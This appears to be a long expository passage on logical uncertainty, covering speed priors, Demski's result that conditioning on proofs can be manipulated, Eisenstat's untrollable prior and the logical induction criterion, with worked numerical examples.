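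For example, suppose each of a thousand sentences has a proof or a refutation of at most 300 bits, and that a proof-searching program is about 500 bits long, plus a few bits for its limit:

| Program | Length | log₂ of running time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search all proofs up to 10^100 bits | 510 | about 10^100 | about 10^100 |
| Search all proofs up to 300 bits | 510 | about 310 | about 820 |
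| Print a stored list of answers | 1,000 | about 10 | about 1,010 |

Dai's program now has almost no weight, and a modest search beats the stored list. The list would win if one of the thousand sentences needed a proof of 2,000 bits. Steiner argued that a stored list will eventually beat brute search under most reasonable ways of combining program length and running time. A list of N answers is only about N bits long, while the time needed to find the proofs grows faster than any computable function of N. The list contains no information about the next sentence, so a reasoner who relied on it would again assign that sentence a probability of 1/2.

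The speed prior does better on the digit question. Suppose the reasoner has seen the last digits of the first thousand primes. A program that continues the calculation to the trillionth prime needs at least about 2^45 steps. Another program could calculate only the first thousand of these digits, in about 2^13 steps, and then guess evenly among 1, 3, 7 and 9. It takes 2^32 times fewer steps, which offsets 32 bits of extra program length. If the instructions for stopping and guessing take 20 extra bits, this program has 2^12, or 4,096, times the weight of the full calculation. The reasoner then gives an ending of 7 a probability of 0.2499, almost exactly the same as the ten-second bettor's. If the extra instructions took 50 bits, the full calculation would dominate and the reasoner would be nearly certain that the last digit is 3.

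Her answer therefore depends on how much weight length gets relative to time, and nobody in the discussion had a principled way to set that weight. Steiner tried to derive it from the value of accurate predictions and the computation they require. He found that a worst-case analysis depended too much on a few very rare cases, and he was unsure how to do an average-case one. A reasoner also has to calculate the mixture, which takes longer than running any one of its programs.

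### True theorems that push a probability around

A reasoner who puts her prior on sentences can condition on each theorem without searching for programs. For Steiner's robot, proving that U implies Q(1) lowered the probability of U from 1/2 to 1/3. A proof of "A implies B" also lowers the probability of A from 1/2 to 1/3 whenever A and B are unrelated sentences with probability 1/2 each. A proof of "not-A implies B" removes the labelling in which both are false, which raises the probability of A to 2/3.

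In general, learning that A implies B multiplies the odds of A by P(B given A), which is never more than 1. Lowering the odds in this way is often reasonable. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski theorem, by which one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this absurd may well lose some confidence in the axiom.

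The trouble is that every sentence implies every theorem. Suppose a reasoner gives Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 1/2 and has not worked out the last digit of the trillionth prime. Someone who has calculated that it is 3 can truthfully tell her, "If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the trillionth prime ends in 3." She had given 3 a probability of 1/4, so her probability for Goldbach's conjecture drops to 1/5. If the person had instead said, "If Goldbach's conjecture is false, the trillionth prime ends in 3," it would have risen to 4/5. In either case, learning the digit would bring it back to 1/2.

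Enough theorems of this kind can move the reasoner's probability for A as close to 0 or 1 as one likes. If each consequence has probability 1/2 and is unrelated to the others, twenty implications from A lower A's probability from 1/2 to less than one in a million. Forty implications from not-A then raise it above 999,999 in a million, and another forty from A lower it to less than one in a million again.

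### Nobody who conditions on proofs is safe

One might hope that a cleverer prior would recognise most of the consequences in advance and leave nothing to exploit. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) shows that no computable prior can do this. The simplest version, which he credits mainly to Garrabrant, assumes three things about the reasoner:

- A program can calculate her probabilities.
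- They respect the logic of "and", "or" and "not".
- She gives no theorem of PA a probability of 0, so she can always condition on the theorems she hears.

Take any sentence A to which she gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who chooses which theorems to show her can then bring that probability as close to 0 or to 1 as he likes:

1. Suppose every theorem T had P(T given A) above 1/2. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2, given A.
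2. One could then write a program that answers "yes" to sentences above 1/2 and "no" to all others. It would always finish, and it would be right about every provable and every refutable sentence.
3. No such program exists. By Gödel's method there is a sentence S that is true exactly when the program answers "no" to S. If it answers "no", anyone can prove S by running the program. If it answers "yes", anyone can refute S in the same way. It is wrong in both cases.
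4. Some theorem T therefore has P(T given A) of at most 1/2. "A implies T" is also a theorem, and hearing it at least halves the odds of A.
5. Her new probabilities still satisfy the three assumptions, so the same trick works again. Applying it to not-A raises the probability of A.

The manipulator never says anything false, yet he can even make the reasoner nearly certain of a refutable sentence. She will remain nearly certain until someone shows her the refutation.

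Demski's main theorem extends this to a reasoner who conditions on "T is provable" instead of on T. He wanted her to respond to each proof in a way she would have endorsed beforehand, so he required her to be coherent in GLS, a logic of provability in which whatever is provable is true. For some undecidable sentences, a manipulator can insert extra theorems into any list so that her probability never settles and keeps coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski later called the GLS requirement highly questionable as a model of limited rationality, but the version that conditions on T does not depend on it.

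Demski worried that a reasoner might mislead herself by looking for proofs in an unlucky order, as Steiner's robot could. This worried him more than an opponent hiding theorems, a problem few mathematicians face. He hoped for a prior that only someone with more computing power than the reasoner could mislead, but thought such a result unlikely. Someone at MIRI suggested that the reasoner also consider how her informant picks the theorems. A visitor to a ball pit who sees ten blue balls should conclude less about the other balls if she knows that somebody is picking out the blue ones. Demski had not found a good way to model this.

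*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) traces the oscillation to a missing hypothesis. No computable distribution over the sentences of arithmetic is coherent, so a computable prior contains no correct hypothesis. The mixture that could not learn from a run of zeros had the same defect.

### A prior over the order of announcements

A reader of Demski's theorem had asked what would keep the probability of an unproved statement within a range narrower than 0 to 1. In 2018 Sam Eisenstat, a researcher at MIRI, found a prior that does this, and Demski presented it in *An Untrollable Mathematician*.

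The construction starts from Demski's process of building a theory by random draws, with two changes by Eisenstat. First, a new sentence only has to be consistent with the others by the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which a computer can check. Second, the order of the draws now has a meaning, because the reasoner treats the sequence as the list of facts that will be revealed to her, in order. When the fifth theorem she sees proved is T, she conditions on "the fifth fact revealed is T", not merely on "T is true".

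Let μ(A) be the chance of drawing A in a single attempt. As long as the announcements so far have not settled A, either A or not-A could come next, so

μ(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ 1 − μ(not-A)

No sequence of theorems can push P(A) outside this range before it settles A. For example, suppose A and not-A each have a 10 per cent chance at every draw. The remaining 80 per cent is spread evenly over a thousand unrelated sentences B₁, B₂ and so on, together with their negations. Someone now announces that A implies B₁, that A implies B₂, and so on:

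| Implications announced | P(A), ordinary conditioning | P(A), Eisenstat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.499 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.490 |
| 100 | below 10^(−30) | 0.417 |
| 1,000 | below 10^(−301) | 0.167 |

The table ignores the tiny chance of drawing the implications themselves. An implication lowers A's probability only if the negation of one of the Bs is drawn before A or not-A. With only a few implications, that seldom happens. With all thousand, each new draw has a 10 per cent chance of being A and a 50 per cent chance of being not-A or the negation of some B, so A's probability is 10/(10 + 50), or 1/6.

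Demski's theorem assumes that the reasoner conditions only on the proved statement, so it does not apply to Eisenstat's process. Ordinary conditioning on "A implies B" lowers the probability of A because the implication is certain to hold if A is false but might fail if A is true. In Eisenstat's process, each draw depends only on earlier announcements, and an implication lowers P(A) only by restricting later announcements.

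The probabilities also converge, and their limits do not depend on the order of the theorems. Some finite set of sentences, including A and not-A, contains almost all the weight of μ. This set has only finitely many labellings, so after some point the theorems rule out no more of them. From then on, the process almost always draws A or not-A before it draws anything outside the set, and further theorems barely affect P(A). If every theorem of PA eventually appears in the stream, the limits form a coherent assignment. By the theorem of Sawin and Demski, the limits are then below 1 for some true universal claims.

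A program can calculate the prior to any accuracy in a known amount of time, because A or not-A will almost certainly appear within a known number of draws. Demski's earlier process needed a halting oracle. This calculation can still take exponential time, though, because it involves checking consistency.

### What the protection costs

The bounds help only with sentences that have a substantial chance of being drawn, and few do, since the chances add up to 1. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn version of the argument, pointed out that for any fixed margin, the probabilities of all but finitely many sentences can come within that margin of both 0 and 1. If μ(A) and μ(not-A) are one in a million, the bounds allow P(A) to fall to one in a million and rise to 999,999 in a million. These swings must eventually die out, but there is no bound on how long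 that takes. The same reader found it unnatural to protect a few instances of a general claim from large swings and not other, seemingly similar instances.

Another participant called the method "a bit cheaty". The reasoner always expects nature to draw the next announcement from the same fixed distribution, whatever she has seen so far. Even after seeing one blue ball after another in the ball pit, she would not suspect that someone was choosing them. She resists manipulation because she never revises this expectation, not because she notices that someone is misleading her.

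That stubbornness also means that confirmed cases teach her very little about the next one. After she conditions on a list of announcements, her probabilities are exactly those of Demski's process with the announced sentences added as axioms. Suppose she has heard that a thousand numbers have Q, and that U, "every number has Q", implies Q(1001). If U, Q(1001) and their negations have equal weight and nothing else bears on them, she gives U a probability of 3/8 and Q(1001) a probability of 5/8, as in the earlier pool of four sentences. She would give the same probabilities if she had heard nothing about the other thousand numbers. Demski's original process already strongly favoured U when conditioned on only twenty confirmed cases. Eisenstat's prior does not, because the announcements rule out possible counterexamples without favouring the theories that predicted the confirmed cases.

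*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* tries to restore this kind of learning. The version of Demski's process that draws random programs can learn this way, because confirming part of a program's list raises the probability of the rest. Eisenstat's prior cannot use such programs, because one of them might print A after any length of time, leaving no known deadline by which A or not-A almost certainly appears. The post instead uses random programs that read the announcements so far and accept or reject a proposed next sentence within a time limit.

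A checking program drops out if it runs out of time, rejects the actual history, or rejects both a sentence and its negation. When the remaining programs disagree about the next sentence, the process picks a side at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and removes the programs on the other side. A program that rejects every sentence of the form "n lacks Q" would make a long run of confirmed cases more likely, so observing such a run should increase the reasoner's trust in that program. She could learn to trust the output of a more powerful computer in the same way.

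The post gives only informal arguments for these properties, and a later note on it describes an unsolved problem. A checking program can accept every announcement for a long time and then reject both A and not-A, which removes it from the pool. The reasoner may then become nearly certain both that a rule has held in every case so far and that it will eventually stop holding.

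## Logical induction as a combination of proof and learning

In early 2016, researchers at MIRI had no method that both learned frequencies and respected logical relations between sentences. The algorithm that passes the generalised Benford test learns frequencies but ignores these relations. The version of Demski's process that draws random programs handles the relations well but has trouble with the frequency of a biased coin. Predicting the last digits of very large primes requires both abilities, because the probabilities for the four possible endings (1, 3, 7 and 9) should add up to 1 and each should be close to 1/4.

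### Respecting relations before proving them

A program that only has to converge can give a theorem any probability until a proof turns up. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues therefore set a deadline that does not depend on the length of the proof. They call the resulting property inductive coherence, also known as uniform coherence.

Let Mₙ(A) be the program's probability for sentence A at stage n. A sequence of sentences A₁, A₂, ... is quickly computable if some other program prints the sentences in order and reaches Aₙ within a time polynomial in n, such as n³ steps. Inductive coherence has three conditions:

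1. The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
2. If each sentence in a quickly computable sequence provably implies the next, Mₙ(Aₙ) approaches some limit.
3. If three quickly computable sequences A, B and C are such that, for every n, the axioms prove that exactly one of Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ is true, then Mₙ(Aₙ) + Mₙ(Bₙ) + Mₙ(Cₙ) approaches 1. The axioms need not settle which one it is.

The last two conditions apply to sentence n at stage n, even if the shortest relevant proof is far too long to find by then. Suppose every Aₙ is a theorem. Then exactly one of Aₙ, "0 = 1" and "0 = 1" is true, so the three probabilities must approach a total of 1. The probability of "0 = 1" approaches 0, so Mₙ(Aₙ) approaches 1. A single sentence repeated forever is a quickly computable sequence, so the conditions also imply ordinary coherence in the limit.

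The sentences "n is the smallest number without Q", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, are mutually exclusive. *Inductive Coherence* proves that the program's probabilities for any such sequence approach 0. A reasoner of this kind who checks cases may keep expecting a counterexample somewhere, but she must eventually stop expecting the next number to be one.

The version of Demski's process that draws random programs meets all three conditions. A single draw can add all of a program's claims to the theory, and so impose a relation between infinitely many sentences. But computing the probability of a single sentence at stage n may take exponentially many steps, or more.

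Inductive coherence does not determine the probabilities for the ten-second bet, though. It requires the probabilities of the four endings to sum to nearly 1, and a reasoner who gives 97 per cent to 7 and 1 per cent to each of the others meets that requirement.

### Prices, announcements and traders

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the list of requirements with a single condition on betting. Each day, the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. On day n she must buy or sell shares of a sentence A at the price Pₙ(A), and a share is worth $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. She can revise all her prices the next day.

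Meanwhile a slow process lists theorems. On day n it might list every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) that has a proof of at most n characters. The listed theorems rule out labellings, just as proofs do for Steiner's robot. A labelling survives on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and labels every sentence listed so far as true.

Each trader is a program that, on day n, produces a plan for buying and selling in time polynomial in n. The plan may depend on all prices through that day, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can cause only a tiny change in the trade. A trader can't use the rule "buy one share below 90 cents and none otherwise". It could instead buy one share at 80 cents or less, half a share at 85 cents, and none at 90 cents or more.

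Trades must vary continuously with prices because some sentences refer to their own price. Let A be the sentence "the price of A today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, A is true and a share is worth $1. Otherwise, A is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. If its trades must vary continuously, there is a price between those where it buys and those where it sells at which it does neither.

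A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. More exactly, the trader's net holdings from all its trades up to day n, including cash, have a total value in each labelling that survives on day n. The trader exploits the reasoner if the set of these values, over every n, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If its proof is announced on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10. After that, each share it owns is worth $1 in every labelling that has not been ruled out, so its profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

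A trader can also profit from sentences that PA neither proves nor disproves. If "PA is consistent" costs 20 cents and its negation costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in any surviving labelling, so the twenty shares are together worth $10, although the trader will never be told which ten have value.

A sequence of prices satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader of this kind exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call any computable sequence that does so a logical inductor. The criterion is weaker than the old ban on Dutch books. A bookmaker who knows the last digit of the trillionth prime can still win money from the ten-second bettor, but to exploit her he would need a fast method that keeps finding such bets forever.

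### One trader and one pattern

Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although PA has no general proof of this. Let sentence n be "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2". PA proves each sentence separately, with a proof that traces the program's run on that input. Sentence n takes almost no time to write down, but suppose its proof appears only on day 2^n.

A trader can bet on the pattern. On day n it looks at the price of sentence n, and if the price is below 90 cents, it buys one share. It then waits for the proof before looking for another bargain. The following prices are invented, and for simplicity the trader always buys a whole share:

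| Day and sentence | Price | Day of the proof | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 cents | 2 | 50 cents |
| 3 | 60 cents | 8 | 40 cents |
| 9 | 70 cents | 512 | 30 cents |
| 513 | 80 cents | about 10^154 | 20 cents |

The trader never has more than 90 cents at stake, and each completed purchase earns at least 10 cents. If the price of sentence n were below 90 cents on day n for infinitely many n, the profits would add up without limit. A logical inductor rules this out, so there is a last day on which it happens. The same argument works for 99 cents or any other price below a dollar, and therefore

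Pₙ(sentence n) approaches 1 as n grows.

The theorem covers every quickly computable sequence of theorems, however long the proofs are. If the sentences are refutable instead, their prices approach 0. Looking at sentence n on day n is arbitrary, because a program that prints every sentence in polynomial time can also print sentence n² on day n, and the theorem applies to that sequence too.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the sequence to the conjectures of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced correct formulas faster than anyone could prove them. G. H. Hardy, who checked them, had good reason to trust the next one before he had a proof. The analogy fits, except that the theorem requires a source that is never wrong.

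### How to find prices that no trader can exploit

It is not obvious that such prices exist, because infinitely many traders react to them. *Logical Induction* gives an algorithm that constructs them for any computable process of announcements.

1. List every combination of a program and a polynomial time limit. If a program misses its limit on some day, it makes no trade that day. The list includes every permitted trader, and on day n the algorithm uses only the first n entries.
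2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Before each trade, scale the copy's order down so that it cannot lose more than its budget in any surviving labelling. A copy that has lost its whole budget in some surviving labelling stops trading.
3. Multiply the trades of entry k with budget b by 2^(−k−b), and add all of them together into one large trader.
4. Set the day's prices so that the large trader gains practically nothing from its trades, whichever labelling is true.

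The budgets and weights limit the large trader's total loss to $2. If any trader on the list could exploit the prices, so could its copy with a large enough budget. The large trader would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited profit and lose at most $2 on all the others, so it would exploit the prices too. Therefore, if the large trader can't exploit the prices, no trader on the list can.

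The fourth step is easy to follow for a single sentence. Suppose that at price p one trader buys 2 × (0.9 − p) shares and another buys 0.5 − p, where a negative number means selling. At 50 cents, together they buy 0.8 shares, so the price is too low. At about 77 cents, the first trader buys 0.27 shares and the second sells the same number, so the large trader, which is the sum of the two, makes no trade.

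With many sentences at once, the orders for one can depend on the prices of all the others. The proof uses a rule that adds to each price the number of shares the large trader would buy, then cuts off the result at 0 and 1. This rule is continuous because the traders' orders change continuously with prices. It also turns any list of prices between 0 and 1 into a list of the same kind, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem it leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices the large trader buys a share only if it costs a full dollar and sells one only if it costs nothing, so it cannot make a profit.

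The algorithm finds a close approximation by trying lists of fractions until it finds one where the large trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any labelling. Over all days, these gains add up to less than $1. The large trader therefore does not exploit the prices, and neither does any other trader on the list.

### Convergence and frequencies

Most of the proofs about logical inductors, like the one about the slow program, show that if the prices lacked some desirable property, a trader could profit from the defect forever. For example, the price of each sentence must converge. If it kept falling below 1/3 and rising above 2/3, a trader could buy low and sell high, earning at least 33 cents on every swing. The reasoner who conditions on one theorem after another has no such protection, so someone who picks the order of the proofs can push her probabilities up and down.

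The limiting prices form a coherent probability assignment. If PA proves that A and B exclude each other but the limit for "A or B" differs from the sum of their limits, a trader can keep profiting by buying the cheaper side and selling the more expensive one every day. Logical inductors also learn to respect such relations before the individual sentences are settled. Suppose exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, and a fast program can list the groups. Then the total price of group n on day n approaches 3 as n grows, even if nobody can yet tell which three are true. Inductive coherence follows as a special case.

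The criterion also covers frequencies. Consider a quickly computable sequence of sentences, each of which PA proves or refutes, and imagine rules that pick out some of them for closer inspection. A rule may give a sentence any weight from 0 to 1, it must work in polynomial time, and it may depend continuously on the prices. The total weight has to be infinite. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted share of true sentences approaches p under every such rule. In that case

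Pₙ(Aₙ) approaches p as n grows.

If the price instead stayed five cents above p on infinitely many sentences, a trader could sell those shares and make an average of about five cents on each. Unlike the irreducible patterns of the Benford test, the definition does not require the proportion of true sentences to approach p at any particular speed, but it does allow the rules used to look for exceptions to depend on the prices.

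The example in *Logical Induction* uses digits of π at positions that grow like the Ackermann function, which soon exceeds any tower of exponents one could write out. If no fast rule can predict these digits, the price of "digit n in this list is a 7" is close to 10 cents on day n. It stays near there until computing the digit becomes feasible, then moves to $0 or $1.

### Calibration, and why a good forecaster can look bad

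A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the sentences to which she gives a probability of 80 per cent turn out true. If a logical inductor prices sentence n close to 80 cents on day n, for infinitely many n, and the share of these sentences that are true approaches a limit, that limit is about 80 per cent.

The share of true sentences may never approach a limit, however. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in a block states that the same unpredictable digit of π is even, so the right probability for the sentences in each new block is 50 per cent. Suppose the fourth block is true and the fifth is false. After the fourth block, at least 1,000 of the 1,111 sentences so far (90 per cent) are true. After the fifth, at most 1,111 of 11,111 (10 per cent) are. A reasoner who said 50 per cent every time would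 look badly calibrated at both points without having made a mistake.

A forecaster can also cheat on calibration. If her 80 per cent forecasts come true too seldom, she can assign 80 per cent to a few sentences she is sure of. A stronger theorem therefore concerns bias. For any fast rule that selects sentences, the average difference between the reasoner's probabilities and the sentences' truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. It converges to 0 if a fast program can determine whether each selected sentence is true before the reasoner has to assign a probability to the next one.

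Logical inductors can price statements about their own prices. For the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents", the price on day n approaches 80 cents, so closely that no trader can tell whether it will be above or below that. A reasoner's price for a sentence today also approaches the price she expects to give it on a later day. Christiano and colleagues set a very similar requirement, that a heuristic estimator be unable to predict its own next estimate.

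### The bound that depends on length

Suppose PA does not refute A. A trader with $1 could buy a share of A when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, without ever spending more than its dollar. If the price fell to 0 in the limit, the trader would own more and more shares, each worth $1 in any surviving labelling that makes A true. The limiting price of A must therefore be above 0.

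*Logical Induction* makes this more precise. Let κ(A) be the number of bits in the shortest input that makes a fixed universal machine print A. There is a constant C above 0 such that, for every A that PA does not refute,

limit of Pₙ(A) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(A)).

If PA does not prove A, the limit is at most 1 − C × 2^(−κ(A)). The guaranteed distance from 0 and 1 is therefore larger for short undecidable sentences than for long ones. As with Demski's prior, this favours open-mindedness about a short sentence more than belief in it, because its negation is also short.

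The trader in this argument may never receive any money. If A is "PA is consistent", no announcement will ever settle it, and the trader profits only in labellings that nobody can rule out. The definition of exploitation deliberately counts these paper profits. Otherwise, the reasoner could let the price of every undecidable sentence fall to 0, which would make it impossible to condition on any of them later.

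The reasoner can condition on a statement B by dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of B and treating any result above 1 as 1. The new prices are a logical inductor for the theory that includes B as an axiom. The cap matters on early days, when the prices may still be inconsistent. For example, if "A and B" is priced at 12 cents and B at 1 cent, the division alone would give A a probability of 1,200 per cent.

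The limiting prices can also replace Solomonoff's universal prior. The language can be extended with new symbols b₁, b₂ and so on, which the axioms don't constrain. The limiting price of any statement that fixes the first n of them is then at least a constant times the universal prior's probability for the same string of bits. No such constant exists in the other direction, because a logical inductor gives positive probability to the set of all consistent ways to complete PA, while the universal prior gives that set probability 0. This zero probability was the defect in the plan to number the sentences of arithmetic and predict their truth values as bits.

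### The three test questions

These theorems apply to the digit question only when it is part of a sequence, such as "the last digit of the 10^n-th prime is 7", in which the trillionth prime is the 12th case. Every sentence that gives the last digit as 2 can be refuted, so the logical inductor's probabilities for these sentences approach 0, and its probabilities for the four possible endings approach a total of 1. If no fast rule predicts the endings better than chance, which nobody has proved, each of the four probabilities approaches 1/4. This agrees with Steiner's robot, but the logical inductor would move to another number if the endings it had already settled showed a different frequency. The theorems don't determine its probability for the trillionth prime, because they concern only what happens as n grows.

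In the next-case question, suppose every number has Q. Each instance is a theorem, and "n has Q" is quick to write, so the price of "n has Q" on day n approaches 1 as n grows. The reasoner needs no proof that connects the instances. She can also learn a property that alternates between odd and even numbers, for which Laplace's rule gave 1/2 forever. If the odd numbers have the property, their instances form a sequence of theorems and those for the even numbers form a sequence of refutable sentences, and she learns both. The prices may become accurate before number 1,001 or long after it.

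The price of "every number has Q" approaches 1 if PA proves the claim and 0 if some number lacks Q. If the claim is true but PA cannot prove it, the price approaches a number strictly between 0 and 1, so the Gaifman condition fails. Garrabrant and colleagues present this failure as unavoidable, because no computable method can both be coherent in the limit and satisfy the condition.

A reasoner who stays unsure of a true universal claim can still become nearly certain that it has no counterexample below a number too large to write down. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and let sentence n be "every number up to f(n) has Q". If the universal claim is true, these sentences are all theorems, so the price of sentence n on day n approaches 1, while the price of the universal claim may stay at, say, 70 cents. The consistency of PA is an example. By day n she is close to certain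 that no proof of at most f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction, but she keeps some doubt about consistency in general, because no announcement ever excludes a nonstandard proof. The theorems do not determine how much a thousand confirmed cases should add to the price of the universal claim.

### How a trader differs from a hypothesis

The construction resembles another mixture over programs, because its traders are programs on a list, with weights that shrink along the list. But a trader can bet on one type of sentence and ignore the rest, while a hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture has to give a probability to every observation and gains or loses weight according to its whole record.

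In Garrabrant's example with odd and even bits, a hypothesis that did well on the odd bits lowered the mixture's probability for the true value of every eighth bit towards 10 per cent. If a reasoner's prices did the same, a trader that knew nothing about the odd bits could buy only the shares for every eighth bit, at around 10 cents, and gain about 90 cents each time. The criterion excludes prices that allow this.

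This also removes the need for a correct hypothesis, which no computable mixture over complete theories contains. No trader has to encode all the truths of arithmetic. One may use the fact that the slow program only outputs 0, 1 or 2, another may use the fact that certain pairs of sentences exclude each other, and a third may only sell whatever has been overpriced in the past. The prices must be set so that none of these traders can exploit them.

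### What the guarantees leave out

The criterion does not constrain prices on any particular day. If we set every price of a logical inductor on day 23 to 0, the result is still a logical inductor. The same is true if we do this for the first billion days, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a billion days. The theorems therefore cannot show that a given price is reasonable, only that unreasonable prices eventually stop.

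Nor can anyone say in general when they will stop. Suppose a computable function gave, for each sentence, a day after which its price stays above 99 per cent if it is a theorem, and similar days for 99.9 per cent and every higher figure. One could then find out whether PA proves any given sentence:

1. Search for a proof. At the same time, keep checking whether the price misses one of its deadlines.
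2. If the sentence is a theorem, the search finds a proof, and the price meets every deadline.
3. If it is not a theorem, the limiting price is below 1, so the price eventually misses a deadline.

One of the two searches always ends, so running both would decide whether a sentence is provable in PA, which no program can do. The argument rules out a computable bound on convergence time that covers all sentences. Good rates are still possible on narrower classes, and Garrabrant and colleagues suggest studying the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence in future work.

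The construction limits how much money a single trader can win, but the limit is too high to be very reassuring. The large trader gains at most $1 in total and loses at most $2 on all the other copies combined, so the copy of entry k with budget b can win at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For entry 20 with a budget of $1, this is about $6.3 million. If the trader earns 10 cents from each wrong price, the reasoner could make about 63 million such mistakes before the trader reaches the limit. A useful trader is unlikely to come as early as place 20. If the list runs through programs in order of length, one that takes 30 bits to write might come near place one billion, and its limit in dollars would have about 300 million digits.

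The running time is just as discouraging. To price 100 sentences to the nearest cent, a brute-force search has about 10^200 possible lists of prices to try, and it may have to check each list against up to 2^100 labellings. The algorithm also works on whatever sentences its traders trade, whether or not they matter to a decision, so it is not the theory Savage asked for, which would take account of the time and effort that thinking takes.

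Garrabrant and colleagues concede all this and call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They defend it by pointing to how much follows from one condition. They collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had asked of a reasoner who is uncertain about mathematics, designed the algorithm to satisfy two of them (computability and resistance to exploitation), and proved formal versions of ten more. They compare this to the support that Dutch book arguments give Bayesian probability theory. They add that they chose polynomial time as the limit on the traders only for convenience. With a stricter limit, the reasoner would notice fewer patterns but could run faster.

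This is a strong argument that the criterion describes part of good mathematical judgement. It gives less support to any single forecast, because a reasoner with ten seconds to think cannot tell whether she is still in the initial stretch of days, for which the criterion guarantees nothing.

### Later work

Eisenstat's 2018 prior improves on logical induction in that a program can calculate it to any accuracy within a known time, but a reasoner who uses it learns almost nothing from confirmed cases. Christiano and colleagues intend their heuristic estimators to respond to a new argument at once, before arguments of that type have a record of success. Mercier and colleagues' 2026 objection to limit-computable probabilities also applies to the limiting prices in logical induction.

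Logical induction has a possible use in game theory. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, discusses pairs of programs that can read each other's source code before choosing whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A program called FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, and two FairBots provably cooperate with each other. In practice, a program can search only for proofs up to some length, and if it finds none, the search gives no estimate of how likely cooperation is.

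Levine proposes using logical induction to supply graded confidence in such cases. The agent would assign a probability to "the opponent cooperates" and adjust it while the search for a proof continues. This is a suggestion in a survey, not a tested method, and the theorems support it only for an agent that meets a long series of opponents and learns whether each one cooperated. An agent that meets one unfamiliar program must assign a probability to a single sentence by a fixed day, and the logical induction criterion allows any probability on that day.
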